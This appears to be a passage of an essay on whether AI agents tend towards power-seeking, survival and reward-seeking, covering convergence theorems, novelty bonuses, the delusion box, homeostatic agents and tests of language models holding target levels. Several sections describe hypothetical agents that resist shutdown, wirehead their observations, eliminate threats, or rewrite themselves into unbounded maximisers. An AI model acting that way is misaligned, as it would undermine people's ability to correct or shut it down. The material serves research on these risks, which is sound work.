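In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the pixel example. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He objected that he had treated a reward function as if it were the agent's goal. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* had explained the difference. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which makes the program more likely to act the same way again, but the trained program doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal.

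*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Its rewards were consistent with at least three goals: having the coin, being at the right-hand end, and running to the right. The last of these is a preference about the agent's own actions, like the twitching robot's. Which row of the table above applies to an agent therefore depends partly on what training produces, and the reward function does not determine that.

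Turner partly changed his mind about this in comments from 2026, writing that he had overlooked how much language models learn about reward from ordinary text before reinforcement learning starts. A model that already has the concept of reward can take it into account when it acts, and training can then reinforce that habit. He now thinks reward might become a primary goal of such systems in practice, and he found evidence for this from Apollo Research convincing. He still maintains that nothing in the equations of reinforcement learning makes reward the goal by definition, since some people know what reinforces their behaviour and do not pursue it.

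### What counts as most goals

Even if we set training aside, we can conclude little from a theorem about most rearrangements unless the rearrangements are somehow likely. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the share of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him any more likely to commit one.

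Thorstad's argument is strongest for agents that learn their values from plenty of reasonably good evidence. If we knew nothing about how an agent got its goals, treating all rearrangements alike might be a sensible way to express our ignorance. Turner and colleagues note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

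Counting the goals that favour survival does not settle whether the conclusion still holds if simpler goals are more likely. Shah, who helped to prove the original theorems, suggested in a discussion of the pixel example that it would, but withdrew the argument after other readers objected. He had argued that for every goal that favours death, many favour staying in control, and each is only a little more complicated because it can be described as the old goal with two utilities swapped. But specifying which of 16 swaps to make takes 4 extra bits. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, each variant is a sixteenth as likely as the original, and all 16 together are only as likely as the original. The variants might have shorter descriptions of their own, so this calculation does not show that simple goals are neutral about survival.

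Real objectives also have far fewer free parameters than one number per state. In later work, Turner considered an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and is scored by a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If at least one weight is positive, a competent agent will stay in the game and gather that resource. If every weight is negative, it will throw its resources away and be indifferent to losing. Rearranging these weights leaves them all negative, so it can't make the agent gather resources. The number of plausible objectives that favour gathering resources therefore depends on which weights a designer might choose, and most designers presumably want an agent that plays the game.

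Thorstad's other main objection is about what counts as a separate future. Suppose engineers replace an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting white sheep or counting black sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either people can make most agents safe by adding a few million harmless states, or a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad finds the second option attractive, but it undermines the counting argument, because the agent might also regard most of its possible futures outside Dreamland as much the same.

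Dreamland works like Turner's dead agent whose moves still count. In both cases, a dead end contains as many distinguishable futures as freedom does, so the reason to avoid it disappears. Counting an agent's options therefore requires judging which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, the kind of judgement Broome asked for.

### More choices, but not always survival

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in instrumental convergence while assuming as little as possible about goals. He considers an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities come from a random process. The process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. He looks at the set of *lotteries* an agent can bring about from a given position, rather than counting futures. A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

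Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more, the random agent is more likely to choose the first, because it can't do worse there and does better for some goals. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival often fits this pattern, assuming that a living agent could do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened after its death. Free information fits it too, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

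Few real choices are so simple, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof uses two positions, pictured here as restaurants with four dishes each. At the Anchor, a guest rules out one dish and the kitchen serves one of the other three at random. At the Crown, she names a favourite and has a one-in-two chance of getting it and a one-in-six chance of getting each of the others.

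A guest who likes everything except liver is sure of a good dinner at the Anchor but has a five-in-six chance at the Crown. A guest who likes nothing but curry has a one-in-three chance at the Anchor and a one-in-two chance at the Crown. Which restaurant gives guests more power therefore depends on whether most of them are easy or hard to please. Tarsney expects his results to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-total control, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful whether an agent is easy or hard to please.

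Tarsney also briefly considers agents with preferences about their own actions. An agent might dislike seeking power, but if we know nothing about it, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power. Tarsney suggests that these possibilities would roughly balance, leaving the agent more likely than not to choose a more powerful position. This is compatible with Turner's result because the two are imagining different agents. Tarsney's agent has goals in the world and some preferences about the means, whereas in Turner's case the utility of each sequence of moves is as arbitrary as everything else and can outweigh the agent's preferences between images. If the agent's preferences about its own moves are weak compared with its preferences between images, the count returns almost to 16 to one.

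Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion with a similar method. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would kill her. With more than two acts, she is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. An uncertain act averages over good and bad outcomes, so its expected utility is rarely the highest or lowest available. But Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or improving her mind would leave less to chance, and Sia might find it harder to predict what a smarter version of herself would do.

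Single decisions may be the wrong test, because resources and survival are supposed to be useful for what comes afterwards. Gallow does find a bias when decisions come in sequence. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, she waits on the first day four times out of five. This holds even though her desires may concern her own choices as well as the prizes. Turner found no such bias for his pixel agent because flipping pixel 1 left it with just as many moves to make, whereas taking a prize leaves Sia with none. Gallow also finds that Sia will often prefer to keep her desires as they are, a bias that matters for agents whose goals can change.

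He argues that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. In another of his cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same decision again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she commits to a plan at the start, she is, other things being equal, much more likely to play than to take the safe option. He also doubts that a bias towards more choices would lead her to get rid of humanity, since other people tend to force decisions on an agent and a world without them might offer fewer choices. Thorstad argues that an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake.

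Phil's taste for variety affects which risks he should take. Suppose his fatigue is 1, each way of spending a day has a basic value of 10, and the end of the loop is worth 0. He starts with one option and can gain another by playing a round of Russian roulette. He should play, because one option averages 0 in the long run and a five-in-six chance of having two is worth 4.17. He should play again for a third option, which would raise his expected average from 5 to 5.56. He should refuse to play for a fourth, because a five-in-six chance of averaging 7.5 is worth 6.25, and he already averages 6.67.

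## Learning agents rewarded for novelty

Most agents have to find out what their options are worth, which gives them a reason to vary what they do besides satiation and a taste for novelty. If a diner who has ordered curry for months tries the new dumplings, we can't tell from her order alone whether she thought they might be better, was tired of curry, or simply wanted something she had never had.

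If she already knew how much she would enjoy each dish, her reason for varying her dinners would determine whether she continued. If she was only looking for the best dish, she would stop. If she was tired of curry, she would carry on, as Phil does, but an old favourite she hadn't eaten for a year would suit her as well as the dumplings. *Novelty-seeking* means valuing an experience because it is new to the agent or teaches the agent something. A novelty-seeker would pay extra for the dumplings even if she knew they tasted exactly as good as the old favourite.

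Variety that comes from looking for information tends to end once the agent has that information. Suppose the diner never tires of anything, curry is worth 3 a night, and the dumplings are worth either 1 or 4, with equal probability. With one night left, she should have curry, since the dumplings are worth only 2.5 on average. With ten nights left, she should try the dumplings first and then eat the better dish on the other nine, for an expected total of 2.5 + 9 × 3.5 = 34, compared with 30 for curry every night. If she had known the dumplings' value from the start, she would have eaten the same dish on all ten nights.

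### Yudkowsky on boredom

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky 2009) describes the same pattern on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips. At first it puts a lot of resources into finding better ways to make them. As the search yields less, it spends more of its time making paperclips by the best method it knows. Aliens without our kind of boredom might likewise spend eternity playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found.

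Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave people boredom because it made them explore, but that people now want a steady supply of new things for its own sake. All rational agents have to weigh exploring against using what they already know, but he warns that this doesn't make them want novelty as we do. *Against Against Boredom*, a later post, shows how boredom could still be useful as a means. An agent that finds it unpleasant when nothing is improving will move on from an option that is only better than its neighbours, and may find a better one. An agent that already knew where the best option was would not need boredom to find it.

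Phil is a counterexample to the broadest version of Yudkowsky's argument, that every expected-utility maximiser eventually repeats itself. He maximises a fixed function and has nothing left to explore, yet he keeps alternating. The paperclip machine repeats itself because its function gives the billionth paperclip the same value as the first. One reader of the post similarly suggested assigning utility to a whole sequence, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, instead of to eating strawberries.

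Whether repetition is common among maximisers depends on which utility functions are likely. If each possible sequence of thirty dinners, chosen from two dishes, had a random utility, the sequence with the highest utility would almost certainly include both dishes, since only two sequences repeat one dish throughout. But it would look like a series of coin tosses, which isn't what people want when they are bored. Yudkowsky's narrower conclusion still holds: a lasting taste for novelty has to be part of the utility function, because sensible exploration will not produce it. A utility function over histories can include such a taste.

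The function also has to specify what counts as new. Yudkowsky notes that a game level with slightly different colours is still the same level, and that nobody should want to get bored with breathing or with learning from evidence. He suggests that something is novel, roughly, if it contains something learnable that one has not yet learned. Some readers doubted that this describes people in general, since many are happy to win the same way year after year, or to play Mario Kart thousands of times.

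### Counts, surprise and progress

Programmers have had to answer the same question because trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. A robot that gets a point only at the exit of a large maze may never reach it by wandering about. They often add a bonus for novelty, and *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual form:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

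The number β sets how much novelty counts. The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has been in state s:

bonus = 1/√N(s)

It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a video game, though, almost every image is new in some detail, so most counts never get past one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the count with an estimate of how familiar an image is. They train a statistical model of the images so far, and compare the probability ρ it gives an image with the probability ρ′ it gives the same image after seeing it once more:

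pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9, as if the agent had seen the image about nine times. An unfamiliar image changes the model more and so has a lower count. With this bonus, an agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in the game.

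A second kind of bonus rewards surprise. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of its error:

bonus = (what it observed − what it predicted)²

A third kind rewards learning. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber 2008), the agent stores its whole history h and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that compression program p needs for h, then

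bonus = C(old program, h) − C(new program, h)

Suppose a lamp alternates between on and off for 1,000 steps. An agent that has not noticed the pattern needs 1,000 bits to record it. Once it notices, it might need only 50 bits, and it earns a one-time bonus of 950 for the bits saved. Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new compression programs on the same history, since otherwise a stretch of easily compressed data could be mistaken for an improvement in the program.

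Under all three bonuses, the value of a scene depends on the agent's past experience. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that this causes trouble for standard learning methods. If an agent observes only the corridor in front of it, the reward for entering that corridor keeps falling even though the observation stays the same. They therefore give the agent its visit counts as well. This makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent observes, and their agents explored better.

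The table of counts is a memory state. If we include it in the description of the agent, the agent has one goal throughout, which is to go where the counts are low, whereas its goal would otherwise seem to change every time it moves. But the table can be large, since a maze with 1,000 places needs 1,000 counts. For a surprise bonus, the memory state includes every adjustable number in the network that makes the predictions, possibly millions of them.

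### The trap of unpredictable input

A bonus for surprise has a well-known weakness. Suppose an agent can look at either of two screens. One always shows white, while the other shows black or white at random. The agent starts by giving white a probability of ½ on both. Each look at the white screen halves the gap between its prediction and the truth. On the random screen, ½ is already the best prediction, so the agent's prediction stays at ½ and the screen keeps surprising it.

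| Look | White screen: error | White screen: progress | Random screen: error | Random screen: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers a screen of random static to a plain white one from the second look onwards, and never has a reason to leave it. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions studies the white screen for a while, gains nothing from the static, and moves on when it can learn more elsewhere. Schmidhuber rewarded prediction error in 1990 but switched to rewarding improvement in 1991 to avoid the noisy-TV problem. His later agent gets no reward from either a dark room or a screen of static, because it can't improve its description of either.

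Such an agent gets bored by different things depending on what it can learn. The digits of π look random to anyone searching for statistical patterns, although a short program generates them. An agent that could not find the program would lose interest in the digits, just as it loses interest in static.

Progress is also harder to measure than error, because a single lucky or unlucky observation can look like a change in skill. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) deal with this by training a second network to estimate how large the predictor's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is that estimate minus the current error. They tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, with and without an extra control that replaced whatever the agent saw with random numbers. Without the extra control, the progress agent covered 76.5 percent of the possible combinations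 of position and speed, less than four of its six rivals. With it, the progress agent covered 67 percent, more than any of them. Adding the control reduced the coverage of one agent rewarded for prediction error from 90.9 percent to 12.8 percent.

### Learning to play without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how well agents learn to play when surprise is their only reward. It used 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two mazes and a version of Pong with a learning agent on each side. Each agent's reward was its error in predicting a compressed description of the next image, since predicting raw pixels worked badly. During training, no agent received the game score, which the researchers used only afterwards to measure how well the agents had played.

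Many of the curious agents learned to play quite well. They outscored an agent that pressed buttons at random in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how the program described the images. For most of training, the share was 67 to 71 percent. Random play is easy to beat, but in *Super Mario Bros.* an agent also found 11 levels and secret rooms, and defeated bosses. The two Pong players kept up rallies for so long that the emulator broke down. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

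Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity helps agents score points in games because designers, wanting to keep players interested, put new things where good play will lead. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scores points and also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Against the ordinary computer opponent in Pong, where seeking novelty does not lead to points, a curious agent kept the ball bouncing instead of trying to score.

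The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they received no reward for staying alive. Learning programs usually receive a signal when a game ends, but the researchers removed it because it reveals too much about how to play well. In Breakout, for example, giving an agent a point for every step it survives is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death only returned the agents to the start of the game. They had seen the start so often that they could predict it well, so returning there earned them little reward.

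Turner's pixel agent has a different reason for staying in control. Flipping the wrong pixel permanently closes off its other futures, whereas losing a life in Breakout only means replaying familiar scenes. If dying took the player to a room it had never seen, the same bonus would reward dying. Whether novelty-seeking protects an agent therefore depends on what the agent has already seen and what follows death.

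Burda and colleagues also put a noisy television in one of their mazes, with an action that changed the channel at random. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Adding a curiosity reward usually solved the maze. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* later confirmed this weakness in methods from 2017 and 2018, which explore much less when an agent can produce noise at will, and Hou and colleagues still describe exploration in noisy environments as an open problem. The 2018 study found that curiosity can teach an agent to play a game without a score, but this works best where the things that surprise the agent are worth learning.

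### Four agents that can fool themselves

An agent that values what it observes may have an easier way to get it than by exploring. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They consider four versions of AIXI, the ideal learner mentioned earlier, each with its own utility function over histories:

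- a reward-seeking agent, whose utility is the reward it observes;
- a goal-seeking agent, which gets 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and less if this takes longer;
- a prediction-seeking agent, which gets 1 for each correct prediction;
- a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined prior probability of all the environments that fit its history h.

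The reward-seeking agent sets the box to permanently show the highest reward once it is confident enough that the box exists. A probability of two thirds is enough if the agent would otherwise earn half the maximum reward on average. An agent whose goal is to see a finished bridge can have the box show it one, which is quicker than building one. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box repeat a single image so that its predictions are always correct.

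The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from writing its own observations. Suppose eight environments are equally likely and each real observation rules out half of those that remain. After three observations, only one is left and the agent's utility has risen from −1 to −1/8. An observation the agent wrote itself would look the same in all eight environments, so it would rule out none. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents such an agent as needing no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

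But this agent and Schmidhuber's would react differently to a noisy screen. In Ring and Orseau's model, every environment is a program that always responds in the same way to the same actions. Each random dot therefore rules out all the programs that would have shown the opposite dot, so the agent keeps gaining knowledge for as long as it watches static. An agent that resists deceiving itself can still waste its time on noise if it defines knowledge this way. Schmidhuber's agent would turn away, because the static doesn't shorten its description of what it has seen.

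Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to alter the agent's program, so that the agent can die. With the box, the reward-seeking agent can get the maximum reward as long as its program is intact. In a simplified case where a damaged agent gets no reward, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because the box hides the real world from them and they can't see danger coming. They might first hide, negotiate or eliminate threats, and use the box once they judge that they are safe. The knowledge-seeking agent needs both an intact program and something left to learn.

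These are mostly informal arguments about ideal agents that no computer could run. They show that survival can be useful to agents with very different aims, including one that no longer cares what happens outside its box. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that knew a picture of a bridge was false would then give it no value. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself.

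### Novelty bonuses for language models

Researchers now also use novelty bonuses to train language models. *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration, 2025) gives a model a bonus for surprising answers, meaning answers whose words the model itself had assigned a low probability. A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the model generates the noise itself, so the method caps the bonus at a fraction of the reward for the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the same weakness in bonuses of this kind.

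The bonus can instead depend on what the agent observes. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes penalizing the agent for observations that add nothing to what it has already seen. This is closer to a visit count than to a bonus for unusual wording.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this work misuses the word "curiosity", because a model that produces more varied answers has not necessarily learned anything about the world. The paper proposes reserving the word for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions as they go, choose actions partly to improve them, and keep what they have learned. This definition resembles that of Schmidhuber, who is one of the paper's authors. But the paper also reports that in WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses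 about its environment, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding progress in prediction, because progress was hard to estimate.

One of their proposed tests resembles the question about known payoffs. If two actions are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the novelty bonus is switched off. An agent that values information only as a means to doing the task has no reason to prefer either action, because each action's task value already includes the value of its information.

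Current agents often fail to follow up discoveries that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 percent. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, in over 90 percent of attempts they saw a description of a command that returns the full solution, but they used it in fewer than 7 percent. Engländer concludes that the agents lack curiosity about their environment. Some may have left the command alone because using it looked like cheating, which would be good behaviour. But the set-ups that made agents most likely to follow up such discoveries also gave the best results on the ordinary versions of the tasks, which had no planted solution.

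## Agents whose needs can be filled

A novelty bonus has no natural upper limit, but an animal that has drunk enough stops drinking. More water would push its body away from the condition in which it works best. *Homeostasis* is the regulation that keeps water, temperature, blood sugar and similar quantities within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to explain where an animal's rewards come from. In their theory, each of these quantities has a *set point*, which is its ideal level. *Drive* measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the fall in drive:

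reward = D(h) − D(h + k)

Here h is the present condition of the body, k is what a drink or a meal adds to it, and D is the drive. The general formula for drive is

D(h) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h₁* is the set point for the first quantity, h₁ is its actual level, and so on. Keramati and Gutkin need n to be larger than m, and m larger than 1, for the theory to fit what animals do. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of an animal that only lacks water is the square of its shortfall. Suppose it is 10 units short and each drink supplies 3.

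| Drink | Shortfall before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 49 | 51 |
| 2 | 7 | 49 | 16 | 33 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The fourth drink takes the animal 2 units past its set point, so taking it is worse than not drinking. In the satiation model from the *Groundhog Day* section, by contrast, another portion always adds some value, however little.

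One need can also reduce the value of filling another. If the animal is 3 units short of water and lacks nothing else, a drink that makes up the shortage is worth 9. If it is also 10 units short of food, the same drink lowers its drive only from about 100.4 to 100, so the drink is worth about 0.4. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

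The first three drinks earn 99 in total, which is exactly how far the drive has fallen. Without discounting, the rewards between two bodily conditions always add up to the same total, whatever happens on the way. An animal that didn't discount would therefore have no reason to drink today instead of next week, or to avoid nearly dying of thirst in between. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting removes this problem. For any course of events that ends at the set point,

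discounted rewards = starting drive − (1 − δ) × discounted drives

where δ is the discount factor. The plan that collects the most reward is therefore also the plan that keeps the body closest to its set point. The animal can't profit from making itself thirsty for the pleasure of drinking, either. With δ = 0.9, raising its drive from 0 to 100 costs 100 now, and removing the thirst one period later earns only 90.

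### The body as a memory

The reward for a drink depends only on how much water is in the animal's body now. The preference looks history-dependent because earlier drinks raise that amount, so the same drink is worth 51 at first and −3 after three others. Two animals with the same shortfall value the drink equally, however different their pasts. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let their simulated animal learn what to do for each combination of its surroundings and its internal condition. Including this condition in the state lets one fixed rule determine the reward, as including visit counts does for the exploring agents.

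The body's water level is thus a memory state, like the diner's satiation stock, but a physiologist can measure it directly. It also reflects events that a record of choices would not contain. An animal drinks more after a hot afternoon than after a cool one, even if it had drunk the same amount beforehand.

This simplification assumes that the set point is fixed. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that changes with experience might explain drug tolerance and obesity. If the set point can change, the memory state has to include its current value as well as the water level.

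### Cold rats and tasteless water

Keramati and Gutkin compared their simulations with earlier experiments by other researchers. In one from 1980, rats received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and each injection followed a distinctive signal. The drop in temperature was large on the first day but gradually shrank, and by the eighth day it was gone. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm up in advance.

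An older version of the theory, in which animals act only to reduce their present drive, does not easily explain why the rats acted before they had any drive to reduce. The simulated rats could respond to the signal by warming up or doing nothing, and they learned to warm up because it kept their temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

The second experiment, from 1969, separated the reward of drinking from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then switched that key off and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The first group started pecking the yellow key regularly and slowed down as their thirst faded. The second group never did, although the water would have helped them just as much. But once animals were drinking, the total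 amount of water determined when they stopped, whether it came through the mouth or went straight to the stomach.

To fit both results, Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates from taste how much a drink will help, and that this estimate sets the reward. The water the animal actually receives changes its body. The estimate can differ from what the drink supplies, which may be why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. Very tasty food may also carry a bonus T, independent of need. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2k), where k is the amount a portion supplies. If a portion supplies 3 units and the bonus is 12, the animal eats as if its set point were 2 units higher.

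These models reproduce the general pattern of known results, but they have adjustable parameters and allow very few actions. The paper presents some of the theory's more distinctive claims, such as that a large enough reward becomes a punishment, as predictions for others to test. Later papers have extended the approach, for example to the appetite for salt (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, 2023) and to eating over longer periods (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, 2024). Keramati and Gutkin leave rewards without a set point, such as company and novelty, as an open problem.

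### Does a full agent stop?

Some people see needs of this kind as a model for safer AI. Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that an agent with several such needs would have less reason to go to extremes, because too much of something harms the goal it was meant to serve.

The drive also favours balance when an agent has several needs. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of both water and food and can make up 4 units in total. Using all 4 on water lowers its drive from 22.6 to 16, while splitting them evenly lowers it to 5.7. If the drive were just the sum of the two shortfalls, both plans would leave it at 4, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the even split.

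An agent like this might not mind being switched off. Suppose it is at its set point now, will be 10 units short of water next period, and will then drink enough to return to the set point. With δ = 0.9, these two periods are worth −100 + 90 = −10 to it. If being switched off counts as a reward of 0 from then on, the agent prefers being switched off. A thirsty agent would want to drink first. But this depends entirely on the reward assigned to being switched off, and in an animal, dying involves enormous deviations from the set points. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals, which start with no knowledge of danger, learn to turn back well before they reach extreme conditions.

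The main counterargument is that an agent with a limited goal can still use unlimited resources. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if its water tank is full at the end of the year, and 0 otherwise. The tank has a 10 percent chance of running dry, and each spare pump halves that chance, so every extra pump raises the agent's expected utility.

| Spare pumps | Expected utility | Gain from the last pump |
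|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.9875 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.9938 | 0.0063 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The gain never reaches zero, so if pumps are free the agent always builds another. For the same reason, Bostrom's agent could spend endless resources making sure it had 32 paperclips. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about an AI whose only goal is for one car to be red. It could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone with blue paint.

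A small loss is enough to stop the agent. If each pump uses up something else that the agent values at 0.01, it builds three and stops. But the loss has to be one that the agent cares about. If the fourth pump would drain a neighbour's well and the agent doesn't care about the neighbour, the agent still has no reason to stop at three.

The cap also changes which risks are worth taking. With ten pumps, the agent has less than 0.0001 left to gain, so it should refuse any plan that adds more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the tank. An agent that values every litre equally would bet its whole supply on a coin toss if winning would more than double that supply.

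An agent with recurring needs, such as thirst, also has a reason to store supplies. How much it stores depends on how patient it is. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a shortage in 100 days counts about one 38,000th as much as one today, so a large reservoir is hardly worth building. With a factor of 0.9999, the later shortage counts 99 percent as much. Keramati and Gutkin's proof holds for both agents. If drive is the square of the shortfall, a secure supply is even more valuable, because a certain shortfall of 5 gives a drive of 25, while an even chance of 0 or 10 gives an average drive of 50.

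The supplement's other main argument is about agents with many goals. People stop wanting oxygen when they have enough to breathe, but they still want other things. If an agent's utility is its oxygen, up to a limit of 10, plus a thousandth of its wealth, then everything it gets after the tenth unit of oxygen goes towards wealth, however little wealth matters to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many complicated goals, at least one of which can probably never be fully satisfied. This seems right for sums of this kind, though they take for granted that the unlimited goal survives. An agent built only from set points has no unlimited goal, and the remaining worries are certainty and storage.

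### Settling for good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough and does not look for a better one. If an agent with the water tank accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, one spare pump is enough. By contrast, an agent that maximises the expected value of a capped utility function still prefers 97.5 percent to 95. The satisficer breaks the independence axiom, which implies that if a full tank is better than an empty one, a higher chance of a full tank is better than a lower one.

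A satisficer has no reason either to build ten pumps or to avoid building them. It might also hand the job to a new program that maximises the chance of a full tank, or rewrite itself as such a program, because that plan also passes the 95 percent mark. If writing a maximiser is easier than designing a pump, it could be the first acceptable plan the satisficer finds. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies a similar path in Omohundro's paper on AI drives, where an AI that wants only to reach one particular goal could improve itself, become a utility maximiser and acquire resources, with every step consistent with its original programming. The post treats the paper as strong evidence that this could happen, which it distinguishes from the claim that it very likely would.

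For satisficers, we think the weaker claim is right. Nothing pushes a satisficer towards becoming a maximiser, so the outcome depends on the order in which it considers its plans. A designer who wants it to stay modest would have to rule out drastic plans separately, for example by limiting how much the agent may use or change.

### Language models asked to hold a level

A system given a target may not behave as if it had one. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple text games ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the full record so far, including separate rewards for each objective, and answered with one or two numbers.

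In the simplest homeostasis game, each model chose how much to consume to keep one bodily level near its target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model earned one point per unit consumed, and lost 10 points for every unit of deviation whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target. Both models mostly succeeded. A second version had two independent levels, which made it equivalent to two copies of the first game, but both models repeatedly lost control of one level.

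In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 above its target. In another, it increased the amount it added by 5 at almost every step. On step 99 it chose 325 units, which earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess of nearly 11,000 was about 110,000 points. It only had to choose zero and wait, which both models did without trouble when there was one level.

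In a third game, the models could divide up to 10 units a step between two totals. Adding to a total earned less as it grew, and imbalance was penalized. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards. By the last step, its 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned 6.3 in the other total. An explicit hint that balance was rewarded improved performance but did not prevent every failure. In the last game, where the models harvested a crop that regrows, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini too little.

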